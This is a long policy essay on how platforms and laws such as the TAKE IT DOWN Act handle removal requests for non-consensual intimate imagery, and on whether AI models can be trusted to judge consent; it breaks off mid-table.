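Meta's policy on adult nudity comes close to hiding everything. The Oversight Board quotes Meta's explanation that it removes sexual imagery by default "to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content". Performers repeatedly bear much of the harm from that choice. The rule uses a single figure for every wrongly hidden post, so the tenth removal from one woman's page counts the same as the first removal from somebody else's.

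Reversing an error also requires someone willing to do it. Mark lost his account even though he had a police report in his favour. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for NCII, warns that the law behind the 48-hour deadline bars claims against platforms for removals in good faith. Harlan and colleagues explain that someone whose lawful picture is wrongly removed could therefore have no recourse. They still favour removing reported images presumptively. Some removal requests are false, but presumptive removal seems right as a short hold on one image, provided the service promptly checks the image and restores it if the report was wrong.

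EFF raises a different objection, that the search itself does harm. Google employees looked through Mark's family photographs, and a later apology could not undo that loss of privacy. EFF adds that LGBT parents may face hostile local police, and that people in autocratic countries may not get a fair hearing. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta's bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, which has led critics to accuse the company of censorship. These reports do not establish that error rates differ between groups, but they are a good reason to measure them. The cost rule leaves out the loss of privacy because it compares only two kinds of error, and people lose privacy even when the scan is correct.

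### Who decides what an error costs

The rule needs only the ratio between the harms of the two errors, but even a ratio assumes that one person's exposure can be weighed against other people's lost posts. At 20 to 1, a service would leave one woman's picture public to avoid wrongly hiding posts by 21 strangers. Many people would reject that however many strangers there were, because small losses to many people may never add up to a large loss to one. An accused person may also have a right not to be reported to the police on weak evidence, even if reporting everyone with similar evidence against them would help more people than it harmed.

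A service could avoid stating a ratio by setting a fixed limit, such as banning someone only if the probability of abuse is at least 95%. But every threshold *t* implies a ratio of *t* / (1 − *t*), so this service acts as if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a miss. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%. Someone who sets a limit out of respect for rights may reasonably deny having weighed one harm against the other. The limit still allows the same number of misses whatever the reason for it, and the people in those pictures are entitled to ask why it was set at that level.

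Companies have the data to estimate probabilities, but they are badly placed to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, because the harm falls mostly on other people. Survivors and performers, including people who are both, know far more about that harm. A legislature or regulator that heard from all of them would be a better judge than a company's own staff. So far, regulators have mostly left the decision to companies. Ofcom tells services to consider the harm to the person depicted, the effect on the uploader and how promptly they can reverse a decision, but it does not say how much each should count.

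A regulator could at least require services to check a sample of their bans and publish how many were correct. A service that banned people on flags that were right only 9% of the time would then have to publicly defend treating a wrongful ban as less than a tenth as bad as a miss.

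## Reports and appeals as a way to supply missing context

A woman who asks a service to take down a picture of herself usually knows whether she agreed to the post, so her request is strong evidence that consent was missing, if it comes from her. In the earlier invented example, 20 of the 25 reports were true, so a report raised the probability of missing consent from 5% to 80%.

Testimony can still be misleading. The sender may not be the person pictured, or may be lying. The person pictured may also have agreed to the post at the time and later changed her mind, so her objection is real even though the statement "I never agreed to this" is false.

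### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main American law on removal requests, defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" given without force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Under the Act, agreeing to have a picture taken, or sending it to one person, does not establish consent to its publication. The law in Jane's state did not make this distinction.

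A valid request is in writing and contains:

- the signature of the depicted person or an authorised representative, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this
- contact details

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act does not specify what counts as reasonable. The word "identical" is also narrow, because it strictly excludes a cropped copy, even though a perceptual hash might well find one.

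The Act settles some questions about likeness that other guidance leaves open. A person can be identifiable by her face, a birthmark or another recognisable feature. The Act covers a synthetic image if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image of her, so it probably doesn't cover a sexual cartoon of a real woman.

The Act doesn't clearly cover people who withdraw their consent. Its removal process is for images "published without the consent" of the person shown, and someone who agreed to a post last year can't truthfully claim that. But she could honestly sign the required statement, because it is in the present tense and says that the image "is not consensual". Performers seem to have a stronger claim. The Act's criminal offences exclude whatever a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting, but the removal process has no such exclusion, so a performer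 can apparently use it when a stranger reposts her work.

### Protection for removing and none against lying

Harlan and colleagues report the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's objection that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is therefore "highly susceptible to abuse". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that platforms do not have to verify a claim or even the identity of the person making it, and that the Act sets no penalty for a knowingly false request. The Act also has no equivalent of the counter-notice in American copyright law, which lets an uploader answer a complaint and get the material restored.

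The financial incentives point the same way. According to University of Michigan School of Information's *What Does It Take to Get Non-Consensual Nudity Removed Online*, a platform that fails to comply could face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable for doing so. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being genuine, and that the government would penalise one wrongful refusal in a hundred. Keeping the picture up then carries an expected penalty of

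0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $53.

Taking down a picture costs the platform almost nothing, so a company that cared only about money would remove it without checking, even if it thought the request was probably false. The good-faith protection covers only removals based on facts from which unlawful publishing "is apparent". It may therefore not protect a platform that ignores obvious signs of a false request, but uploaders can't count on that.

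Leaving out verification is defensible. Victims would have to send a passport or a new photograph of themselves to the company hosting the abuse, and every check would use up some of the 48 hours. It is harder to see why Congress left out a penalty for lying or a way to get lawful pictures restored, because neither would have delayed a genuine removal.

The Initiative also objects to the Act's exemption for sites whose operators choose most of the content. The exemption does not apply to a site that publishes NCII in the regular course of its business, so it mainly protects sites that publish it only occasionally.

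### Enforcement so far

The Act's criminal provisions produced results first. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum sentence for publishing one image is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor, so most of Strahler's sentence must come from other charges or from the number of offences.

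The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties on 19 May 2026. The same day, it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no way to make one (FTC, 2026). The week before, its chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline.

The next day the agency sent warnings to 12 websites that offer to make people in photographs appear nude, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The agency did not name the sites publicly, but alleged that they had no process for removal requests. In the letter, FTC staff wrote that they had "reason to believe" the site was violating the Act, which falls short of a formal finding. On 23 September the agency was still inviting complaints in its *How to report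 a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). None of these steps included a fine. A company therefore has little evidence for estimating its expected penalty, and one that thinks the chance of a fine is close to zero may not bother to answer removal requests.

The British government announced a 48-hour limit in February 2026, through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Harlan and colleagues say it matches the American one. Under Ofcom's existing guidance, a report from the depicted person is enough to infer that consent is missing unless something contradicts it. If the limit works alongside that standard, it mostly determines how long a company may spend looking for contradicting evidence.

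Ofcom also wants people to have to report less often. One of its officials told ITV News that under its hash-matching measure "you need to report it once", according to STV News. Asked about the abusive images still circulating, Ofcom admitted that companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be".

### What happens to a report in practice

For their study of seven services, Harlan and colleagues went through each reporting process step by step between February and May 2026, as a depicted person would. None of the seven defines consent in its guidelines. Some list signs that it is missing, and the lists differ:

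| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| How many conditions have to hold? | Any one of the first three, plus the last | All of them |
| Conditions | A vengeful caption or comment; an independent source, such as the police or the press; a report from the person shown or someone with the same name; the image is non-commercial and shows nudity or a sexual act | The image shows the person in an intimate state; she did not consent to it or to its publication; nobody is currently paying her to commercialise it |

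Meta's list gives substantial weight to what the depicted person says. It checks identity by matching names, which is quick, but an impostor can pass by changing an account name, and a performer who uses a stage name may fail. Reddit's policy also covers only non-commercial images. A performer whose work has been stolen could therefore have a valid request under the Act but no claim under the platform's own policy.

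Most of the platforms ask the reporter to pick one category from a menu, even though non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) often comes with threats or a published home address. Facebook and Instagram put NCII under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content". Reddit lists non-consensual intimate media and the Act at the top level of its menu. Snapchat asks people to report twice, once in the app and once on a web form.

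X, Snapchat and Google also provide a free-text box. A woman could use it to explain that the man who posted the picture is her ex-husband, or that she sent it to one person in confidence, which is information a classifier lacks. But the platforms do not tell her whether a person or a program will read it. No platform gives a clear date for a decision or a way to ask about one. In the meantime, TikTok and X hide the picture from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else.

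This method documents what the forms ask for but doesn't measure how quickly platforms remove pictures, and people simulating a report are calmer than people making a real one. Some forms were also changing as the deadline approached. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, a guide from that month, lists Bluesky as requiring people to log in before reporting, which shuts out anyone who left the site to escape an abuser.

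Between April and August 2025, Li and colleagues interviewed 13 American adults who had been through the reporting process. They describe it as hostile, opaque and ineffective. People had to look at the abusive material again to report it and had to fit what had happened into categories that did not match. Platforms often denied that the complaint was legitimate or never answered, and in some cases they penalised the person who had complained. Harlan and colleagues recount one such case, in which Reddit prevented a woman from reporting the man who was abusing her after she had repeatedly blocked him.

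The researchers interpret this as institutional betrayal, a psychology term for the harm an institution adds to a trauma by how it responds, or by not responding, when the victim depended on it. The thirteen interviews predate the 48-hour duty and are too few to show how common such treatment is, but they show that a platform can receive the missing information about consent and still fail to use it. Refuge's 2022 research also found that more than half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse got no response, and 41% had reported the same content more than three times.

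### The audit of X

Li Qiwei, who led the interview study, had earlier led an audit of X, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). The researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images and reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. According to heise online's *Study*, X also temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted the images reported for copyright, but did not warn the accounts that had posted the others.

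The sample is small, but the result is very unlikely to be chance. If X was going to remove 25 of the 50 images regardless of the type of report, the probability that those would be exactly the 25 reported for copyright is 1 / C(50, 25), or about one in 126 trillion. The audit gives a less precise estimate of the removal rate for nudity reports. Even if X removed 11% of images reported this way, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no removals in 25 independent reports.

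X was no better able to check who owned a picture than whether the woman in it had agreed, yet it accepted people's word about ownership and not about consent. The obvious explanation is that a platform can become liable for infringement if it ignores a proper copyright notice, whereas no federal law then required X to remove non-consensual intimate imagery.

Lawyers had long recommended the copyright route for this reason, and Li and colleagues still called it the main one in 2025, despite the risk to the complainant's privacy. Only the copyright owner can use it, and that is normally whoever took the picture. Jane could not have used it because her boyfriend held the camera.

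Since May 2026, a valid NCII request has also carried a deadline and a penalty, and X's form now has an option for reports under the Act. The audit therefore shows what X did when only copyright requests had legal force, and researchers should repeat it under the new rules.

### Believing the reporter when the target is a performer

Harlan and colleagues favour presumptive removal, which would require only a signed statement from the depicted person. This rule is sensible for most people because few strangers have reason to impersonate an ordinary woman in an intimate picture, and someone who never consented has no document to prove that.

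Performers are different because people do have reasons to lie about them. Rivals want their customers, and some people want them gone. The overall share of genuine requests can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 removal requests, of which 9,500 are genuine. Of the 500 false ones, 400 target pictures that performers have posted on their own accounts, while only 100 genuine requests concern such pictures, perhaps from a co-performer who never agreed to publication. Then 95% of all requests are genuine, but only 20% of those about performers' own posts are.

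| Where the picture is | Genuine requests | False requests | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performer's own account | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Anywhere else | 9,400 | 100 | 99% |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

If a platform believed everyone, it would be right 95% of the time overall but wrong in four out of five cases about performers. It could truthfully report the 95% figure without ever noticing how often it was wrong about performers.

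Even at 20%, a short hold on the picture might be justified, given how much more harm a miss does. But the platform isn't justified in ignoring the picture's history when it receives another request. Once the performer has shown that she is the person in the picture and that she posted it, another unsigned or unverifiable complaint adds very little. A hundred complaints may add no more than one, because a single organiser can produce them all. A platform can fairly ask the hundredth sender for better evidence of identity than it asked of the first, though an American platform that does so risks missing the deadline on a valid request.

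Performers also have historical reasons to doubt that platforms will take this trouble. In 2018 Congress passed two laws, known together as SESTA-FOSTA, that made platforms liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. According to Li and colleagues, many platforms responded by banning or heavily restricting material connected with consensual sex work. Critics think the laws may have increased the risks to sex workers, including those who were victims of NCII.

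Nobody outside the companies knows how many removal requests are false. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The other 69,000 or so could include lies, but also duplicates, posts that were already gone, and wrong guesses by strangers. Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the share of reported images that they review and find not to be NCII. A separate figure for performers' accounts would make this more useful.

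### Complaints and outside bodies in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides much of what the American law leaves out. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must give people at least six months to complain about a moderation decision free of charge. This right covers both uploaders whose content was removed and people whose reports were refused. Platforms may use software to help review complaints but may not decide them by software alone. They must also temporarily stop handling reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

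Someone who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The service is free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the body's fee if it loses. The body may take up to 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and its decision does not bind the platform.

That timetable suits an uploader far better than a depicted person. A performer who gets her page back after three months has lost income, but a woman who waits three months to win a ruling that a platform should have removed her picture has had it in public the whole time. The internal complaint matters more to her, but it helps only if someone reads it quickly.

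### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Between October and December 2025, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta later restored 750,000 of the items, or 84%. Harlan and colleagues rightly think this raises questions about the accuracy of the original decisions. But the 84% covers only decisions that users appealed, so it is not Meta's overall error rate.

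People choose whether to appeal, and those who know they broke the rules have less reason to do so. Let *N* be the number of removals, *A* the number appealed and *R* the number reversed. If every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate is at least *R* / *N*, which assumes that all the unappealed removals were right, and at most (*R* + *N* − *A*) / *N*, which assumes that they were all wrong. If Meta made 20 million such removals (an invented figure), the error rate would be between 3.75% and 99.3%. Reviewing a random sample of all removals could narrow that range, which appeals alone cannot do.

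The assumption that appeals end correctly is also doubtful, especially for NCII. If an uploader claims that the woman in a picture consented and the platform believes him, restoring the picture counts as correcting an error when it may be a new one. Some reversals also overturn reasonable decisions. For example, a moderator may reasonably remove a picture because of a signed request, and the appeal may then succeed because the performer proves that she didn't make the request. When an outside body decides the appeal, a platform can lose a case it might have won because it sent no evidence.

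A low reversal rate is not reassuring either, because it would also be low if people gave up on their appeals or if the second reviewer simply repeated the first reviewer's decision.

### Two images and one matching bank

In July 2024, Meta's Oversight Board decided two cases about explicit AI-generated images of female public figures, one Indian and one American. The images were similar enough that the same rule should have covered both, but Meta handled them very differently.

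A user reported the image of the Indian woman on Instagram as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, the same period the American law now gives a platform to take an image down, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal in the same way. Meta removed the image only after the user took the case to the Board and the Board selected it.

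The image of the American woman appeared in a Facebook group for AI art. Meta's policy staff had already removed an earlier copy and added the image to a matching bank, which Meta uses to recognise repeat posts. The bank detected the new post automatically. The person who posted it appealed, and Meta's system also closed that appeal without review.

When the Board asked why Meta had added only one of the images to the bank, Meta answered that it had relied on news coverage. The press had written about the American image but had not initially written about the Indian one. The Board found this worrying because most people in such images are not famous and will never get press coverage. It was also concerned that Meta automatically closed appeals about sexual abuse.

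The Board ruled that both images had to be removed. It recommended that Meta move the rule from its bullying policy to its sexual exploitation policy and replace the word "derogatory" with "non-consensual". It also wanted Meta to treat AI generation as a sign that consent is missing. This would help people who cannot report an image because they don't know it exists, but it would also lead Meta to misjudge some synthetic pictures that adults make of themselves.

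Harlan and colleagues found that by 2026 Meta's policy on NCII was under adult sexual exploitation and explicitly covered AI-generated images. But the signs of missing consent they list for Meta are still a vengeful context, an independent source and a report from the person shown. A private woman who hasn't seen the image is therefore in much the same position as before, unless the poster wrote something vengeful beside it.

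### What an uploader could show

If a platform removes a picture after a request and the uploader appeals, insisting that the woman agreed, it is reasonable to expect him to produce the evidence. He may have a record of her permission if she gave it, but she has nothing to produce if she never did. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses, though, and the woman bears most of the consequences.

| Evidence | What it supports | Cost to the depicted person |
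|---|---|---|
| The original file, with its date and camera data | The uploader probably took the picture | Little, but it is no evidence of consent |
| Messages in which she agrees | She gave some permission at some time | Strangers read her private conversations |
| A signed release | She accepted a producer's terms | Her legal name becomes attached to the picture |
| An identity check that matches her to the account | She controls the account that posted it | A company holds her documents and a scan of her face |
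| A new statement from her | Whether she consents now | Someone has to contact her, perhaps while the uploader is in the room |

A new statement from the person depicted is the best evidence of consent because it is current and firsthand, but it is also the easiest to obtain by pressure. A woman who lives with the uploader may confirm her consent because refusing would be dangerous, and under the American definition a coerced statement is not consent. Platforms could reduce this risk by contacting her through the details on her original request and never telling the uploader what she answered. Some couples will lose appeals they deserved to win because they have no records and don't want to hand over their messages. That seems a smaller wrong than restoring a picture because the platform believed the uploader over her.

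### Consent records on adult sites

Commercial pornography is the one area where people routinely document consent in advance. American federal law has long required producers to check performers' identity documents and keep records of their ages. Age is a requirement that cannot be waived, but a producer can comply with this law without recording whether anyone consented. Payment companies have gone further. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required adult sites that take its cards to have documented proof of the age, identity and consent of everyone shown, to review material before publishing it, and to deal with complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven business days. Sites covered by the American law that sets a 48-hour limit must still meet that shorter deadline.

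Such a record would settle many false reports. If a stranger claims to be the woman in a video, the site can compare the claim with the identity document it already holds. The record is much weaker evidence that the woman consented freely. In 2020 a court in San Diego awarded nearly $13 million to 22 women whom a producer of online pornography had defrauded. They had signed contracts that would have looked valid to a moderator, but they signed after being falsely assured that the videos would not appear on the internet.

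The records link legal names and passports to sexual videos, so they could do enormous harm if someone stole them. They also don't help when a stranger reposts a video on another site.

A person can also withdraw consent after signing a release. Harlan and colleagues note that some adult sites, including OnlyFans, have policies under which commercial imagery can then become NCII. Under such a policy, the site can't use an old release to reject a new takedown request from the same person. Its records are then most useful for confirming that the person making the request is the one who signed.

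## Whether the judgment can be delegated to a model

An adult site could give a model everything it holds about a video, including the signed release, the identity documents, the messages between producer and performer, and the performer's new request to take the video down. Even with this evidence beyond the imagery, the model might be the wrong judge, because it may lack some of the facts, the skill to weigh them, or the authority to decide.

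### Facts, skill and authority

A woman's closest friend has no authority to agree to a picture's publication on the woman's behalf, even if the friend is an excellent judge of character and knows the woman's opinions, her history and every message she sent about the picture. A new moderator, by contrast, has the platform's authority to remove posts but may know nothing about the people in them.

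More context can supply missing facts, and better models can weigh those facts better. In the RuleSafe-VL test, models did much worse than human experts even when given the missing context, so they lacked skill as well as facts. Newer models have probably closed some of that gap. But no amount of knowledge or skill would authorise the friend, and it is hard to see why it would authorise a model.

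Research on courts helps separate the effect of having more facts from the effect of skill. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which some judges did better than an algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers trained a model with details from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, it predicted the successful judges' decisions better and the other judges' decisions worse. The successful judges were apparently using facts that the algorithm did not have.

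Whether an intimate picture is consensual or abusive can depend on who posts it, much as whether a slur is friendly or hateful can depend on who writes it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, meaning that they use them among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community. No system's judgments reliably matched theirs, and all eight systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

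Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Definitions don't include facts such as who wrote a post, so the models may have failed partly because they lacked those facts. Their uneven results across communities suggest that they also lacked skill, although they were old models, such as GPT-4o.

### The argument from consent

One argument against delegation would apply even to a model with all the facts and perfect judgment.

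1. Consent to an intimate image is the depicted person's to give.
2. A prediction that she would consent is not her consent.
3. A final decision that rests on such a prediction therefore puts the model's guess in place of her choice.

Few people would deny the first premise. The second also holds for ordinary favours. If a woman always lends her ladder, a neighbour who takes it without asking can be nearly certain she would have agreed, but he does not have her permission. She might have refused this time, and the point of asking is to let her decide. Even on the view that consent is a state of mind, she must actually have been in that state, and it is not enough that she probably would have been if asked.

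A good objection to this conclusion is that moderators mostly need to know whether the woman pictured did consent, and only sometimes whether she would have. A jury in a rape trial also decides whether a woman consented, without consenting for her. A model that infers from a verified account that a performer posted her own picture is finding evidence of a choice she made. The argument therefore does not rule out using models to establish what happened, but it does rule out publishing a picture because the woman would probably not mind, or standing by a finding that she consented after she has said she does not.

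The argument also applies more strongly to keeping a picture up than to taking it down. Consent removes the woman's objection to publication, but it does not oblige a platform to carry the picture. If a model wrongly keeps a picture up, it exposes her against her will. Wrongly removing a performer's picture also harms her, because it overrides her wishes and may cost her money, but it does not publish anything she wanted to keep private.

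### The unconscious patient

In an emergency, doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking, usually because they presume she would agree. If presumed consent can justify surgery, it might also justify leaving an intimate photograph online.

Medical ethicists have debated for more than a decade whether software could make such presumptions more accurate. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed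 a version based on a language model trained further on data about the individual patient.

Human judgment, the alternative to using a model, can be poor. According to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, the decisions of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates are often no better than chance.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains the common objection that correlations with age, race or income do not reflect a patient's own values. A personalised model partly answers this. According to *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, whether it answers the deeper worry depends on what autonomy means. If autonomy means making the decision oneself (sovereignty), a prediction does nothing for it, but neither does a relative's guess. If it means that what happens to a patient fits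 her own preferences (authenticity), an accurate prediction serves it well. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics by defenders of the personalised model, accepts that some of the objections have merit but denies that they are reasons not to build one.

Even if doctors may rely on a model's prediction of what a patient would want, the argument for doing so depends on conditions that rarely hold for intimate images: the patient can't answer, waiting could kill her, and the treatment is for her benefit. The woman in a photograph can usually answer, delaying publication doesn't harm her, and publication often benefits someone else. A doctor who used a predictor to avoid waking a sleeping patient would wrong her even if the prediction was correct.

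A woman who doesn't know that a picture of her is online is more like the unconscious patient, because she has had no chance to object. But the presumption that protects her is that she would refuse, so a service could hide the picture and let her reverse the decision if she doesn't mind it being online. The comparison with medicine therefore supports models that hide pictures provisionally much better than it supports models that approve them. It doesn't support hiding a picture that a performer has plainly posted herself, since she has already made her choice.

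### A model that is right 99% of the time

A model that correctly classified 99% of the images posted without consent and 99% of those posted with it would be far more accurate than any existing system. If 500,000 of 10 million intimate images had been posted without consent, it would miss 5,000 of those and wrongly flag 95,000 of the others. Anyone who rejects such a model on principle has to accept that many more women would be left exposed without it.

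The model's accuracy becomes a problem when a woman disagrees with it. Among the images it clears, only about 1 in 1,900 was posted without consent. Now someone says that she is the woman in one of them and asks the service to remove it. In the earlier invented example, such requests concerned 20 of the 50 images posted without consent and 5 of the other 950, so they were 76 times as common for the first group. If the model's errors are unrelated to who sends requests, the odds that this picture lacked consent become

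(0.5 / 940.5) × 76 ≈ 0.04,

or a probability of about 4%. A service that treated her request as one more piece of evidence would keep the picture up. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 1/21, it would not even hide the picture while it checked. With a model that was right 99.9% of the time, the probability would be about 0.4%, so a better model would give the service more reason to ignore her.

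If she is the person shown, this is the wrong result. Her request to take the picture down is a refusal, whether or not the model was right about what she had agreed to earlier. The service needs to find out who sent the request, and a model may well help with that, but a prediction about her consent is no longer relevant to whether the picture stays up.

Her refusal does not settle whether the uploader deserves a ban, though. That depends on what she had agreed to when he posted the picture, and her word doesn't settle that any more than his does. Someone has to weigh the messages and the two accounts of what happened. A very accurate model's judgment would be useful evidence, as an expert witness's testimony can be.

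### The case for delegation

A human moderator who guesses from a picture that the woman agreed also puts a guess in place of her choice, so the argument from consent is no reason to prefer his guess to a model's. If neither has authority over her consent, it seems reasonable to use whichever makes fewer mistakes at a lower cost.

People were recently better than models at routine classification. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 videos, looking for drugs, violence and children's content that advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers had an F1 of 0.98 and the two best models had 0.91, but the reviewers cost $974 and one of those two models cost $28. The reviewers had an advantage because the senior colleague who checked their work shared their training. The models sometimes made mistakes that a person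 would not. Two of them classified a video about a "grass dealer", which was a lawn care company, as being about drugs.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better. Meta (2026) reports that its more advanced systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Judging solicitation is more like judging consent than judging drugs or violence is, because a moderator has to interpret what the poster means. But a moderator can identify solicitation from the poster's own words, which can't establish what somebody else agreed to.

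People are also inconsistent. In the Bluesky study, two researchers compared decisions on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had disagreed, and judged which was better. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. By contrast, the models' decisions stayed the same for 95% to 96% of posts when Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy they supplied. Consistency helps people get equal treatment, but a consistent model can also repeat the same mistake on every similar post.

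When two people give conflicting accounts, human judges may favour the more powerful one. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 participants whom they supported in real disputes between customers and merchants on a Chinese review platform. Participants who judged alone showed five biases in favour of the merchants. Most of these biases were weaker among participants who also saw suggestions labelled as AI, but one was stronger and a new one appeared. The researchers had written the suggestions from real moderators' judgments, so the experiment shows the effect of good advice with an AI label, not how fair a model would be. An uploader with a large following and a confident knowledge of the rules might benefit from similar biases in human judges in a dispute with an ex-girlfriend.

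Moderation also harms the people who do it. Levi and colleagues cite research documenting the psychological effects of viewing disturbing material all day. Each human review of an intimate image also shows it to one more stranger, and the woman pictured could reasonably prefer software for that reason alone.

This case is strong, and it refutes the view that a moderator's guess about consent is better simply because a person made it. The evidence from practice is less encouraging. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group counted only takedowns it heard about, and better publicity might explain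 part of the rise. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who said it had become "so much more difficult" to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case.

Models may also repeat the mistakes they are meant to correct. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta's moderation models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Such a model learns to predict what a reviewer would have decided, so if reviewers tended to believe uploaders over the women who reported them, its decisions would also favor uploaders. It would still look accurate when Meta tested it against more of those reviewers' decisions.

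### Who answers for the decision

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting what a community values, and that giving a model the written rules takes some of this work away from people. It adds that a model's decisions reflect past language, while a community's use of language keeps changing. Developers can update a model, so this second point is a stronger objection to the model's authority than to its skill, because someone still has to decide what the community's rules should now be.

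Ofcom gives accountability as one reason for human review, and says reviewers make better decisions when they can understand how the software produced a result. A model can write an explanation on request. But if definitions change a model's explanations more than its decisions, as they did for reclaimed slurs, the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. A woman could then successfully challenge the explanation without changing the decision.

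To be accountable, someone must be able to change the decision and have something to lose if it is wrong. A contractor with a few seconds per image has little power to change anything, so making him the final reviewer adds little accountability. The company's managers have that power whether they use contractors or models. They can't transfer their responsibility to a model, because a model has no job, money or reputation to lose. Replacing moderators with models therefore need not reduce accountability, but it will if managers treat the model's output as final.

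### Deference to automated scores

Many services propose to keep a person in charge by having a model score each image and a reviewer decide. This works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the score. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Moderators with a long queue also have reason to avoid the extra effort of correcting a model's score.

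*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that flight crews checked their instruments less with automation present, and that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It reports that in an experiment by Green and Chen, giving people a risk score did not make their assessments of criminal defendants more accurate and in some conditions increased racial disparities. *Man and machine* reports that people in a Green and Chen study from the same year did become more accurate with the algorithm's advice, but remained less accurate than the algorithm. In both accounts, adding a person did not produce better judgments than the software's own.

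Studies disagree about how much people defer to automated recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing something close to their real job. Judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine*, while other studies found that people frequently overrode the software. The 70% rate doesn't prove that the judges deferred to the tool, since they may have reached many of the same decisions on their own.

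Moderators are experts of a kind, but they often lack the time and independent information that seem to protect experts from deferring too readily to a model. A reviewer who sees only an intimate picture and a score of 0.93 has no independent basis for disagreeing with the score. Suppose a reviewer working alone with the account history would notice 80 of every 100 wrong flags. If he accepts half of all flags without looking further, he will correct only 40, yet the company can still truthfully say that a person reviewed all 100.

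*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. A company can make reviewers record a judgment before they see the score, require reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limit workloads, and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the score. These all take time, which the score was meant to save. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports on a plan that would leave less time for these remedies unless the remaining reviewers handle far fewer cases.

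### Three ways to divide the work

A service can let a model decide, have a model choose which images a human reviewer decides on, or go by the depicted person's word and use software to find copies. The table shows what would probably happen in five cases.

| Case | A model decides | A model sorts, a person decides | The depicted person's word decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ex-partner posts a picture without a caption, and the woman doesn't know | It stays up | It stays up, because the model never sends it to anyone | It stays up |
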